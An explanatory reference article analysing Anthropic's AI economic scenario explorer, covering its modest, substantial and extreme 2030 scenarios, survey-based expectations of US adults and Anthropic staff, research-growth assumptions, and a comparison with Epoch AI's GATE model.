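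Differences in education are a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may have hurt graduates' job prospects, or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what they learn in college. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

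The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted while base pay did not, which would suggest a wage rigidity above 0.5, although base pay excludes bonuses and stock. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports the reverse, with slower wage growth in exposed occupations and no significant difference in employment. But wages in those occupations were already growing more slowly in 2015–2019, so this is weak evidence that AI affected pay.

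In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that AI had quickly changed how people in Denmark did their jobs without changing what they earned. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or working hours. Employers had reorganized work and created new tasks, such as overseeing AI. Workers who adopted AI were moving into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, whereas in the model workers move out of exposed work.

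McCrory also wrote in July that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far, Fortune (2026) reported. Brookings describes the early research on AI and labor demand as inconclusive overall and considers any findings from current data weak signals about the future.

The lack of a broad effect is consistent with all the scenarios, because the knowledge jobs AI removes in the model by mid-2026 equal only about 0.2 percent of all jobs. The gap among young workers is harder to reconcile with the model. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the gap in exposed occupations amounts to at most about 1 percent of all jobs. If AI caused even half of that, and older workers in the same occupations didn't gain jobs to offset it, AI would already have removed more knowledge jobs than it does in the model.

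## What the three built-in scenarios show

Each built-in scenario sets all the assumptions about AI at once. The table lists the main assumptions and the state of the economy that Korinek and colleagues calculate for January 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Capability, m | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption, d | – | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
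| Productivity gain, a | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share, ψ | – | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio, ρ | – | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount, μ | – | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP, gap from no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP, trillions at 2025 prices | $33.6 | $34.1 | $36.3 | $44.4 |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
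| Average wage, gap from no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage, gap | 0 | 0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, gap | 0 | 1.1% | 5.9% | 33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, other workers | 5.4% | little change | about 4.8% | about 3.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

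The figures for other workers' unemployment are approximate because they come from subtracting unemployed knowledge workers from the total. Their unemployment rate falls as AI spreads, since employers advertise more jobs in growing occupations and people who already belong to those occupations find these jobs most easily.

The modest scenario's GDP gain equals about ten months of ordinary growth at 2 percent, the substantial scenario's four years and the extreme scenario's fourteen. Growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent the US economy reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would be higher than the annual peaks after the global financial crisis (just under 10 percent) and during the Covid-19 recession (about 8 percent).

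### Why the growth figures seem to disagree

On the explorer's page, Anthropic describes the substantial scenario as one in which the economy grows at twice its normal rate of 2 percent. The resulting 4 percent fits the average over the whole period, while the 5.4 percent in the table covers only the final year. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, charted the explorer's GDP paths from January 2026, when GDP is about $31 trillion in every scenario. Reaching $36.3 trillion four years later takes average growth of 3.8 to 4 percent a year. Growth rises from roughly 3.3 percent in 2027 to a little over 4 percent in 2028 and 5.4 percent in 2029.

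The difference between average and final-year growth is even larger in the extreme scenario. GDP in 2030 is 40 percent higher than in mid-2026, an average of under 10 percent a year, while growth in the final year is 15.4 percent. Anthropic's statement that the economy doubles every four and a half years applies only if that final-year rate continues after 2030.

The choice of baseline matters too. The same $44.4 trillion is 32 percent above the no-AI path, 40 percent above GDP in mid-2026 and 49 percent above GDP in 2024. Anthropic writes that knowledge workers' wages in the extreme scenario "fall by more than 10% by 2030", but in the model they are 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, on which wages rise by about 6 percent after mid-2026. Compared with their mid-2026 level, knowledge workers' wages fall by about 6 percent.

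Korinek and colleagues also report growth rates in logarithms. These are nearly the same as ordinary growth rates at 2 percent, but a logarithmic rate of 15.4 percent equals an ordinary rate of 16.6 percent.

### Changing how much AI automates

The scenarios change many assumptions at once, so comparing them doesn't show which ones matter. A simple test is to keep the extreme scenario's capability, adoption and productivity gain but use the modest scenario's automation share and reinstatement ratio. AI still does 30 percent of all work and saves as much on each task, but it automates half of that work instead of 90 percent, and one new human task appears for every two it takes over.

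The figures below are this reference's own calculation, using the exact equations of Korinek and colleagues. To keep the calculation short enough to check by hand, it assumes that everyone has a job, that the economy can add any amount of capital without raising its price, and that AI has no effect on research. With the modest values, ψmd = 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, and e^(−0.5a) = e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.670.

1. The labor share is 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × ψmd × (e^(−0.5a) − ρ)]. The product inside the brackets is 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.170, or 0.015, so the labor share is 0.585. Compared with 0.6, that is a change of −0.026 in logarithms.
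2. Employment outside knowledge work rises by −ln(1 − md × [1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−0.5a)]). The square brackets contain 1 − 0.25 − 0.335, or 0.415. Multiplying by 0.30 gives 0.124, and the rise is 0.133 in logarithms.
3. The change in the wage is the sum of these two changes divided by 1 − σ, or 0.5. That is (−0.026 + 0.133) / 0.5, or 0.214, which means wages 24 percent above the no-AI path.
4. The change in output is the change in the wage minus the change in the labor share, 0.214 + 0.026. The result is 0.240, or 27 percent.

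The other column follows the same steps with the extreme scenario's ψ and ρ. The last three rows repeat both calculations with the explorer's usual capital supply elasticity of 3, which also requires solving for the price of capital.

| Extreme capability, adoption and gain | Extreme ψ and ρ | Modest ψ and ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss of human work | 27% | 7.5% |
| Jobs in knowledge work | −23% | −9% |
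| Total factor productivity | +13% | +13% |
| **Capital at an unchanged price** | | |
| Capital stock | +101% | +32% |
| Output | +58% | +27% |
| Wage | +29% | +24% |
| Labor share | 49% | 58.5% |
| **Capital supply elasticity of 3** | | |
| Output | +43% | +24% |
| Wage | +6.5% | +17.5% |
| Labor share | 45% | 57% |

Productivity rises by 13 percent in both columns because neither ψ nor ρ affects it. Output rises more than twice as much with the extreme values when capital is plentiful, and almost all of the difference comes from extra capital. The economy in the left column has to double its stock of machines, buildings and computers.

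More automation raises wages slightly more if capital stays cheap. Workers receive the whole saving in either case, but work done by machines doesn't become more expensive when wages rise. With an elasticity of 3, more automation raises wages less, because heavy automation drives up the price of capital.

The number of people who have to leave knowledge work is the same at either elasticity. Changing only ψ and ρ lowers it from 23 percent of knowledge jobs to 9 percent. So a user who expects very capable AI in wide use can still expect a labor market much closer to the one in the substantial scenario than to the one in the extreme scenario.

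### The limits of the sliders

Users can go beyond the extreme scenario in the explorer. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*, the most extreme settings produce an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment. Users can also set adoption to zero, which produces the no-AI path regardless of the capability setting.

If "today's" means mid-2026, the most extreme settings add only about 10 percentage points to the 40 percent growth in the extreme scenario, while unemployment is about two and a half times as high. Part of the reason growth rises so little must be that people without jobs produce nothing, which offsets some of the output gained from additional AI. Nearly all the extra unemployment falls on knowledge workers. At a national rate of 30 percent, about half of the people still attached to knowledge work would have no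 job.

These limits describe the range of the tool's inputs, not how likely the results are. The settings that produce 30 percent unemployment use the most disruptive answer to every question, and few people would choose all of those answers.

### Who gains and who loses in the extreme scenario

Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because the economy is a third larger but workers get about three quarters of their old share of it. But pay shifts from knowledge workers to other workers. Based on the percentages in Korinek and colleagues' results, knowledge workers' total pay is about $3.9 trillion a year lower than on the no-AI path, a loss of 31 percent. Workers in other occupations, including people who have moved into them, receive about $4.0 trillion more. The owners of capital receive an extra $10.9 trillion, as much as the whole rise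 in GDP.

These groups overlap, since many knowledge workers own shares or have pensions that do. The model doesn't track households, so it can't show how much of their lost pay these workers would recover as investors, though someone in their twenties with no savings would recover none.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP ($3.9 trillion out of $44.4 trillion) would restore knowledge workers' income to its no-AI level. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They write that the transfer would leave the rest of the economy "more than 20 percent ahead", but by their own figures it would be about 50 percent ahead. If knowledge workers end up with exactly what they would have had without AI, everyone else keeps the entire $10.9 trillion rise in GDP, on top of the roughly $21 trillion they would have received without AI.

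That figure leaves out the cost of the extra $66 trillion of capital, which is about $7.6 trillion a year at the normal 11.5 cents per dollar. After that cost, only about $3.3 trillion of the GDP gain remains, and the rest of the economy would be about 16 percent ahead after compensating knowledge workers. The winners could still afford the compensation, but it would take more than half of their gain after capital costs.

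Clark told NPR that growth on this scale would give policymakers options that are "unimaginable today". Governments would collect the extra tax revenue only if they taxed capital. Total pay hardly changes in the scenario, so taxes on wages would bring in about as much as they would have without AI, while more people claimed unemployment benefits. Funding the whole transfer from the additional capital income would require a tax of about 36 percent on that income. Taxing capital that heavily could discourage the investment that produces the growth, a response the model doesn't include.

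Whether any government would do this is a political question. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers of this size in response to a new technology have no precedent. After competition from Chinese imports damaged parts of the United States, most of the people who lost out received no such compensation.

### Too extreme or too modest

According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic doesn't say who made each criticism.

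The growth rate is the best reason to call the extreme scenario a thought experiment. In the essay Nolan describes, Imas and Moll, one of the reviewers, dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Their example is a prediction that people will be ten times richer in 15 years, which requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario has the same growth rate in 2029, once converted from logarithms.

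One of Moll's conditions for such growth is that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. The extreme scenario reaches that growth without meeting this condition, since people in the model spend less in total on a task when its cost falls. It relies instead on an investment boom of about half of GDP a year, which is reason enough to doubt its GDP figure.

But the job losses remain even if you reject the GDP figure, because the number of people who have to leave knowledge work doesn't depend on how much capital the economy can add, as the example with ψ and ρ showed. In practice, a shortage of computing power would probably also slow the spread of AI and so reduce the losses, but the model includes this effect only if the user lowers adoption too. The thought-experiment label therefore fits the extreme scenario's growth better than its unemployment.

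The complaint about the modest scenario is fair when it comes to the low capability value and flat productivity gain, but the scenario's results are easier to defend. If AI could affect 40 percent of all work in 2030 but adoption stayed at its mid-2026 level of 10 percent, people would do 4 percent of their work with AI, the same share as in the modest scenario. Ramp's Kharazian told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies hadn't yet built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers, which is a reason to expect something like this.

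Published estimates also range from modest to extreme. Korinek and colleagues compare the modest scenario's GDP gain with Acemoglu's estimate and similar ones from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The substantial scenario matches forecasts that banks and consulting firms published in 2023, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate that productivity growth would rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Korinek and colleagues compare the extreme scenario with studies of AI that can do everything people can and with *AI 2027*, a narrative of very rapid AI progress. The modest scenario thus has much more conventional economic research behind it than the extreme one, although that research is older than today's AI systems.

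### How the economy compares so far

US growth has recently been faster than in any of the scenarios. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second. The table shows the model's implied growth for the same quarter and for the following year. This reference again calculated the table's figures itself, and they leave out any output lost to unemployment.

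| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | about 7% |
| Fall in the labor share, 2024 to mid-2026, points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fall in the labor share, 2024 to start of 2028, points | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Labor force that has to leave knowledge work by start of 2028 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

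A single quarter of growth is too noisy to tell the paths apart, so it can't show that the extreme scenario is under way. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then revised it by 0.9 points, which is more than the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charted swings in growth from 0.1 percent in early 2025 to 4 percent one quarter later, and back to 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

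Brown attributed the upward revision to consumer spending, software investment and the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data center adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody uses the computers productively afterward. In the scenarios, GDP rises because AI makes work cheaper and because the added capital produces something. Several reviewers asked Anthropic to make clearer that the model leaves out the boost to demand from building data centers. Strong growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence for any of the three paths, though it shows that companies are willing to invest heavily.

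A full year of growth will be more informative. Growth of 7 percent in 2027 would be hard to explain without AI. Growth between 2 and 3.5 percent would rule out the extreme path, but the modest and substantial paths would still be hard to tell apart, because ordinary business cycles easily move growth by a percentage point.

Labor's share of income is also easy to misread. In the model's substantial scenario, it starts at 60 percent and falls to 56.1 percent in 2030. Brown reported in September that it had fallen to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter, so a direct comparison would suggest that the economy had already passed the scenario's 2030 level.

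The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. Korinek and colleagues chose 60 percent as a conventional value for the whole economy. Published labor shares can differ by several points, depending on whether they cover all income or only business income, and on how they treat the self-employed. Self-employed earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on investment. The valid comparison is the change in a single series over time. The model implies a fall of less than one point between 2024 and mid-2026 in every scenario, which is too small to separate from the usual movements in profits. Corporate profits rose strongly, by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, but profits can rise for many reasons other than AI.

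By the start of 2028, the labor share should be a better guide than it is now. A drop of almost four points from its 2024 level would be as large as the one the substantial scenario produces by 2030. But the labor share was already falling before AI, as Brown mentions, while the model holds it constant on the no-AI path, so some of any further fall would probably have happened without AI.

It will probably take longer to tell the scenarios apart by unemployment. The model's normal rate is 3.8 percent, and a national rate near 4 percent in late 2026 fits all three scenarios. Even the extreme scenario requires only about 2.7 percent of the labor force to have left knowledge work by the start of 2028, and some of those people will have found other jobs. A mild recession could raise unemployment by as much. Comparing the unemployment rates of knowledge workers and everyone else would be more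 informative, because a typical recession hits construction and factory workers hard, while in the scenarios unemployment outside knowledge work stays level or falls.

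## What US adults assume

Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs to the three built-in scenarios. To find out what other people would choose, they had the polling company Morning Consult ask 10,980 US adults versions of the explorer's five questions between 11 and 23 August 2026. When they ran the answers through the model, the typical result was an economy close to the one in the substantial scenario.

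### The survey

Respondents came from Morning Consult's online panel. Their answers are weighted so that the sample matches the adult population by age, gender, education, race, region and income. Morning Consult screened out people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. Each respondent was randomly assigned a questionnaire about either 2027 or 2030, and the model uses only the 2030 answers.

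The capability question asks when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. From easiest to hardest, as respondents ranked them, the tasks are:

1. writing routine business emails and documents
2. doing a small business's monthly bookkeeping
3. preparing a personal tax return
4. negotiating a routine commercial contract
5. building and maintaining a software product
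6. carrying out a scientific study and getting it published
7. running a small online business at a profit with no employees
8. making a discovery important enough for a Nobel Prize

Korinek and colleagues give detailed answers for four of them. The first three columns are cumulative.

| Task | AI can already do it | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
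| Software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Online business, no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
| Nobel-level discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

US adults are split on the hardest task, making a Nobel-level discovery. About four in ten expect AI to do it by 2030, another four in ten say it never will, and about a fifth expect it after 2030. Some respondents were probably expressing a general attitude to AI rather than making forecasts. Nearly one in five say AI will never write a routine email as well as a professional, and 12 percent say it can already do Nobel-level science.

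### From answers to settings

As an example of the conversion, a hypothetical respondent might expect AI to manage the four easiest tasks by 2030 but not the other four.

| Question | Answer | Calculation | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Four of the eight tasks by 2030 | 4/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 | m = 0.30 |
| Adoption | People will use AI for 25–49% of the tasks it can do | Midpoint of the range | d = 0.37 |
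| Automation | Emails: AI alone. Bookkeeping and tax: mostly AI, with workers checking. Contracts: mostly workers. Software: workers alone | (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) / 4 | ψ = 0.50 |
| Productivity | A suitable task takes about half the time | ln(1/0.5) | a = 0.69 |
| Adjustment | 7–12 months to find a job in a new occupation | 0.17 × 3/9.5 | μ = 0.05 |

In the capability row, 0.62 is knowledge work's share of the economy's labor. The row uses 0.95 because Korinek and colleagues assume that people will still do 5 percent of knowledge work in person even if AI masters all eight tasks. The automation question covers only the first five tasks, and this respondent's average excludes software because AI isn't doing it.

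With these settings and everyone in work, the model's equations put output about 8.5 percent above the no-AI path.

Two coding rules apply to extreme answers. If someone says that AI makes a task slower, the answer is coded as a productivity gain of zero, because a worker could stop using AI. If someone thinks a displaced worker would need more than three years to find a new job, or would never find one, the answer is coded as a search discount of zero, which means that unemployed knowledge workers in the model can never move into other occupations.

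### The typical answers and what they imply

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each person who answered all five questions, then took the median of each result.

| | Median | Middle half of respondents | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settings** | | | |
| Capability, m | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Adoption, d | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Automation share, ψ | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.75 |
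| Productivity gain, a | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 | 0.45 |
| Search discount, μ | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 | 0.08 |
| **Implied economy in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, gap from no-AI path | 8.6% | 3% to 19% | 8.3% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 5.3% | 3% to 10% | 5.4% |
| Average wage, gap from no-AI path | 2.6% | 0% to 13% | 2.1% |
| Knowledge workers' wage, gap | 0.6% | −2% to 7% | −0.3% |
| Labor share | 57.2% | 55% to 59% | 56.1% |
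| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | −4.2% | −9% to −1% | −3.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 4.6% | 4% to 6% | 4.6% |

US adults' median assumptions differ from those of the substantial scenario but produce roughly the same economy. The median respondent expects AI to be more capable than in that scenario, able to do six of the eight tasks, but to work alongside people more often. Multiplying the three medians gives the share of all work that AI would do outright, which is 8.3 percent (0.44 × 0.40 × 0.47), compared with 9 percent in the substantial scenario. Job losses in the model depend mainly on that share, so they are about the same.

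Respondents' answers vary widely around the medians. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply a GDP gain of about 3 percent or less, and another quarter gave answers that imply 19 percent or more. They disagree especially sharply about time savings. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expect it to at least halve the time. Anthropic says on the explorer's page that around 10 percent of respondents are in line with the extreme scenario.

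In the typical respondent's scenario on the same page, the economy is 10 percent larger than it would be without AI and unemployment is around 5 percent. The technical report gives these figures as 8.6 and 4.6 percent, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

### How much depends on the method

In total, 3,259 people answered all five questions. If the random assignment was even, about 5,500 people got the 2030 questionnaire, so roughly six in ten of them answered everything. The others said "not sure" at least once. They may well have less experience of AI, but it's hard to guess which way their answers would have moved the result.

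A more serious problem is that part of the match with the substantial scenario comes from assumptions respondents didn't choose. The survey didn't ask about new tasks for people, the speed at which growing occupations advertise jobs, how slowly wages adjust, or how easily the economy adds capital. Korinek and colleagues set all four at the substantial scenario's values for every respondent. Someone convinced that AI will create plenty of new work could not say so, although that belief alone can move the average wage by more than 2 percent.

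The capability setting also depends on which tasks were on the list. Each task counts for about 12 percent of knowledge work, whether it is writing emails or winning a Nobel Prize. Suppose the median respondent expects AI to do all but the two hardest of the eight tasks. If the Nobel task were removed, the same beliefs would give a score of six out of seven and m would be 0.50, the extreme scenario's value. If a second task of Nobel difficulty were added instead, the score would be six out of nine and m would be 0.39.

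In the same survey, Morning Consult asked employed people what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that AI will be able to do about as well as they can by 2030. The median among knowledge workers was 27 percent, far below the 71 percent of knowledge work within AI's reach based on the task list. Korinek and colleagues call this pattern common in surveys about new technology. Using 27 percent instead would put m at 0.17, below even the modest scenario's 0.20, and would cut the implied GDP gain by more than half.

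Neither figure is a good measurement. People know the awkward parts of their own jobs, which a one-line description of somebody else's task leaves out, but they also have reasons to think they are hard to replace. The 27 percent figure looks low. By the measure behind the model's starting value, AI use already covered 22 percent of knowledge workers' task time in late 2025, so 27 percent in 2030 would mean almost no progress. The true figure is probably between the two, a range that includes the capability values of both the modest and substantial scenarios.

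The productivity question has a flaw that is easier to fix. Respondents were asked how long a task takes with *today's* AI, but their answer is used as the productivity gain for 2030. Those who expect AI to save much more time by then couldn't say so, which biases the figure downward. The question also covers a task that AI is well suited for, while the model's input should be an average over everything people do with AI, which biases the figure upward. The survey doesn't show which bias is larger.

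The median gain of 0.44 is also less precise than it looks. The middle respondent falls almost exactly on the line between "a little less time", which Korinek and colleagues code as 0.22, and "about half the time", which they code as 0.69. They got 0.44 by treating people as evenly spread within each answer, so its closeness to the substantial scenario's 0.45 is partly luck. The implied GDP figures don't have this problem, because they use each person's coded answer.

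### Asking for forecasts directly

The model calculated the GDP and unemployment figures in the table above from the respondents' answers. The respondents didn't forecast these figures themselves and might reject them.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people directly for economic forecasts and got much lower growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2 percent, but the Morning Consult answers imply 5.3 percent in the final year and an average of a little over 4 percent from mid-2026.

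The economists surveyed thought AI would probably make moderate or rapid progress by 2030, giving this an average probability of 61.4 percent. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which goes beyond the explorer's extreme scenario, where AI affects no physical work. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5 percent in that case. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and the experts as a whole attributed about half of that decline to AI.

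People asked for a growth rate may start from the familiar 2 percent and add a little. That could explain the public's answer, but it is less convincing for economists, who cited slow adoption, an aging population, policy responses and infrastructure shortages as reasons for theirs. Users can enter slow adoption in the explorer, but it has no setting for policy responses.

The comparison has limits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, gives the sample as 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, at least five months before the Morning Consult survey, and AI has improved a lot since. A better test would ask the same people both kinds of question, so they could see whether they accept the growth rate their own assumptions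 produce.

The public does seem to expect change in the same direction as the model's projections. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it will create more jobs. The poll didn't measure how large people expected either effect to be, so its results fit the substantial and extreme scenarios equally well.

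In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64 percent feared AI would cost people their jobs. This was the most common fear in every state, though people can fear job losses without thinking them likely. Nolan reported that worries in the August survey centered on younger people and entry-level jobs, where the evidence of an effect from AI is also strongest so far.

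### Anthropic's own staff

In October, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared the August respondents with Anthropic employees and found that the two groups' expectations differ enormously.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
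| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |

A Korean-language forum summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists 1,334 Anthropic employees in the study. It gives the median growth rate that the model calculates for 2030 as 5.4 percent for US adults and 17.1 percent for the employees. The typical employee's assumptions therefore lead to faster growth than the extreme scenario.

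Anthropic staff may know more than the public because they use AI heavily and see new models early. They may also overestimate its effects, since many of them write software, where AI helps unusually much, and they chose to work at a company that expects AI to transform the economy. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in growth. If staff answered the same productivity question as the public, the biggest source of disagreement about 2030 is how much time AI saves today, which researchers can measure.

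Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work anticipate higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. They conclude that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how it would affect jobs. The questionnaire evidently asked about unemployment in some form, though the model's 4.6 percent doesn't use those answers.

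Karger and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about experts. They attributed most of the experts' disagreement over the long-run economy to different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different views of how fast AI will improve. Both findings can be true, since one concerns the link between a person's own job and unemployment and the other concerns forecasts for the whole economy. But the gap between 5.4 and 17.1 percent can't show which source of disagreement matters more, because the model applies the same equations to everyone. Any difference in its results must come from people's answers about AI, even if they also disagree about how the economy works.

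## Faster research and the case for higher growth

Besides making existing work cheaper, AI could speed up the discovery of new technology, and many predictions of explosive growth depend on this. The explorer's model includes faster research, but even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent above the no-AI path. Models in which AI research also improves AI can produce much faster growth, and Korinek helped write one.

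### How research works in the model

Korinek and colleagues represent technology as a stock of ideas, A, which makes people more productive at every task. It grows at the rate

growth of ideas = ν × R / A^2.86

where R is research effort, measured by the goods and services that research budgets buy, and ν is a constant. The exponent reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. It is based on work by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, research effort has to grow by about 2.86 percent to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

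Without AI, ideas grow by 1.67 percent a year, which requires research effort to grow by about 4.8 percent a year. GDP grows by only 2 percent a year, so research has to rise from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030.

AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so it increases research effort only by increasing GDP. If GDP is 5 percent higher, the research budget is too. Ideas then grow almost 5 percent faster, which raises TFP growth only from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year.

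| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget in 2030, gap from no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth of ideas in the final year (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |
| Stock of ideas in 2030, gap from no-AI path | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Eventual gap if the budget stayed that much larger | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10% |

The last row uses the long-run elasticity of 0.35 (1/2.86), so a 1 percent larger research budget eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent. In the extreme scenario, the log of the 2030 budget is 0.28 higher, which eventually raises the log of the stock of ideas by about 0.10 (0.28 × 0.35).

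Most of that gain would come long after 2030. If the budget stayed 32 percent larger, the stock of ideas would take about 13 years to get halfway to its new level. The budget is that much larger only at the end of the scenario, so more than half of the 0.6 percent gain comes in 2029. It adds about 0.4 percentage points to TFP, out of a total rise of 13.4 percent.

### Self-improvement as an assumption

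In the model, discoveries make people more productive but never make AI more capable or cheaper to use. Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, are in effect "hard-coded" into the productivity gain. A user who expects AI to speed up its own development has to enter their own estimate of how capable AI will be by 2030.

Research in the model is also no more automated than the rest of the economy. Research spending buys the same mix of goods and services as other spending, including physical work that AI doesn't affect. That may be reasonable for a chemistry lab, but it poorly describes software research, which needs programmers and computers but very little physical work.

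Both simplifications make the effect of research look smaller, and Korinek and colleagues accept that their innovation effects are "likely a lower bound". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a March 2026 essay, raises the same problem with an earlier model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. The essay points out that a model with a single stock of ideas can't represent self-improving AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from any others. The explorer's model also has a single stock.

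The model's assumption that doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery at any scale has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this can't hold indefinitely, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. If doubling the effort raised the speed of discovery by only about 40 percent, the extreme scenario's gain in ideas by 2030 would be roughly 0.3 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

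Entering a higher productivity gain is also an imperfect substitute for the missing feedback, because it produces a one-time increase in TFP rather than growth that keeps accelerating. Doubling the extreme scenario's gain from 0.80 to 1.6 means a dollar buys five times as much of the work AI does as it did without AI, rather than 2.2 times. TFP then ends up 23 percent above the no-AI path instead of 13 percent.

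### GATE

The closest counterpart to the explorer is GATE, an interactive model of AI and the world economy that Epoch AI released in 2025. Users of the explorer enter what AI will be able to do, while GATE calculates this from other inputs, including how much computing power full automation requires, how productive research is, how efficient hardware can become and how costly it is to expand capital quickly. GATE's users can also change how much human and AI work depend on each other.

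As *GATE* (2025) explains, the model then runs through a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips, chip factories and data centers, and in research on hardware and software. This increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Using more of it to train AI increases the share of tasks AI can do. Using more of it to run AI adds digital workers to those tasks.
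3. Automation raises output, and the economy invests part of the increase in more AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE may exceed 20 percent a year once AI automates 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The first result is fairly close to the extreme scenario, in which AI automates 27 percent of all work and growth reaches 15.4 percent.

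Growth in GATE depends heavily on how it handles investment. An imaginary planner, who by default knows exactly how AI will develop, decides how much the whole world invests to maximize the value of consumption over time. Real investors don't know whether a data center will pay off, and they don't receive all the benefits if it does. GATE has optional settings for both problems. Unlike the explorer, it also represents the choice between saving and consumption.

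The explorer is more informative about workers than GATE, in which displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave the labor force for good. GATE also leaves out new tasks for people.

### When growth feeds on itself

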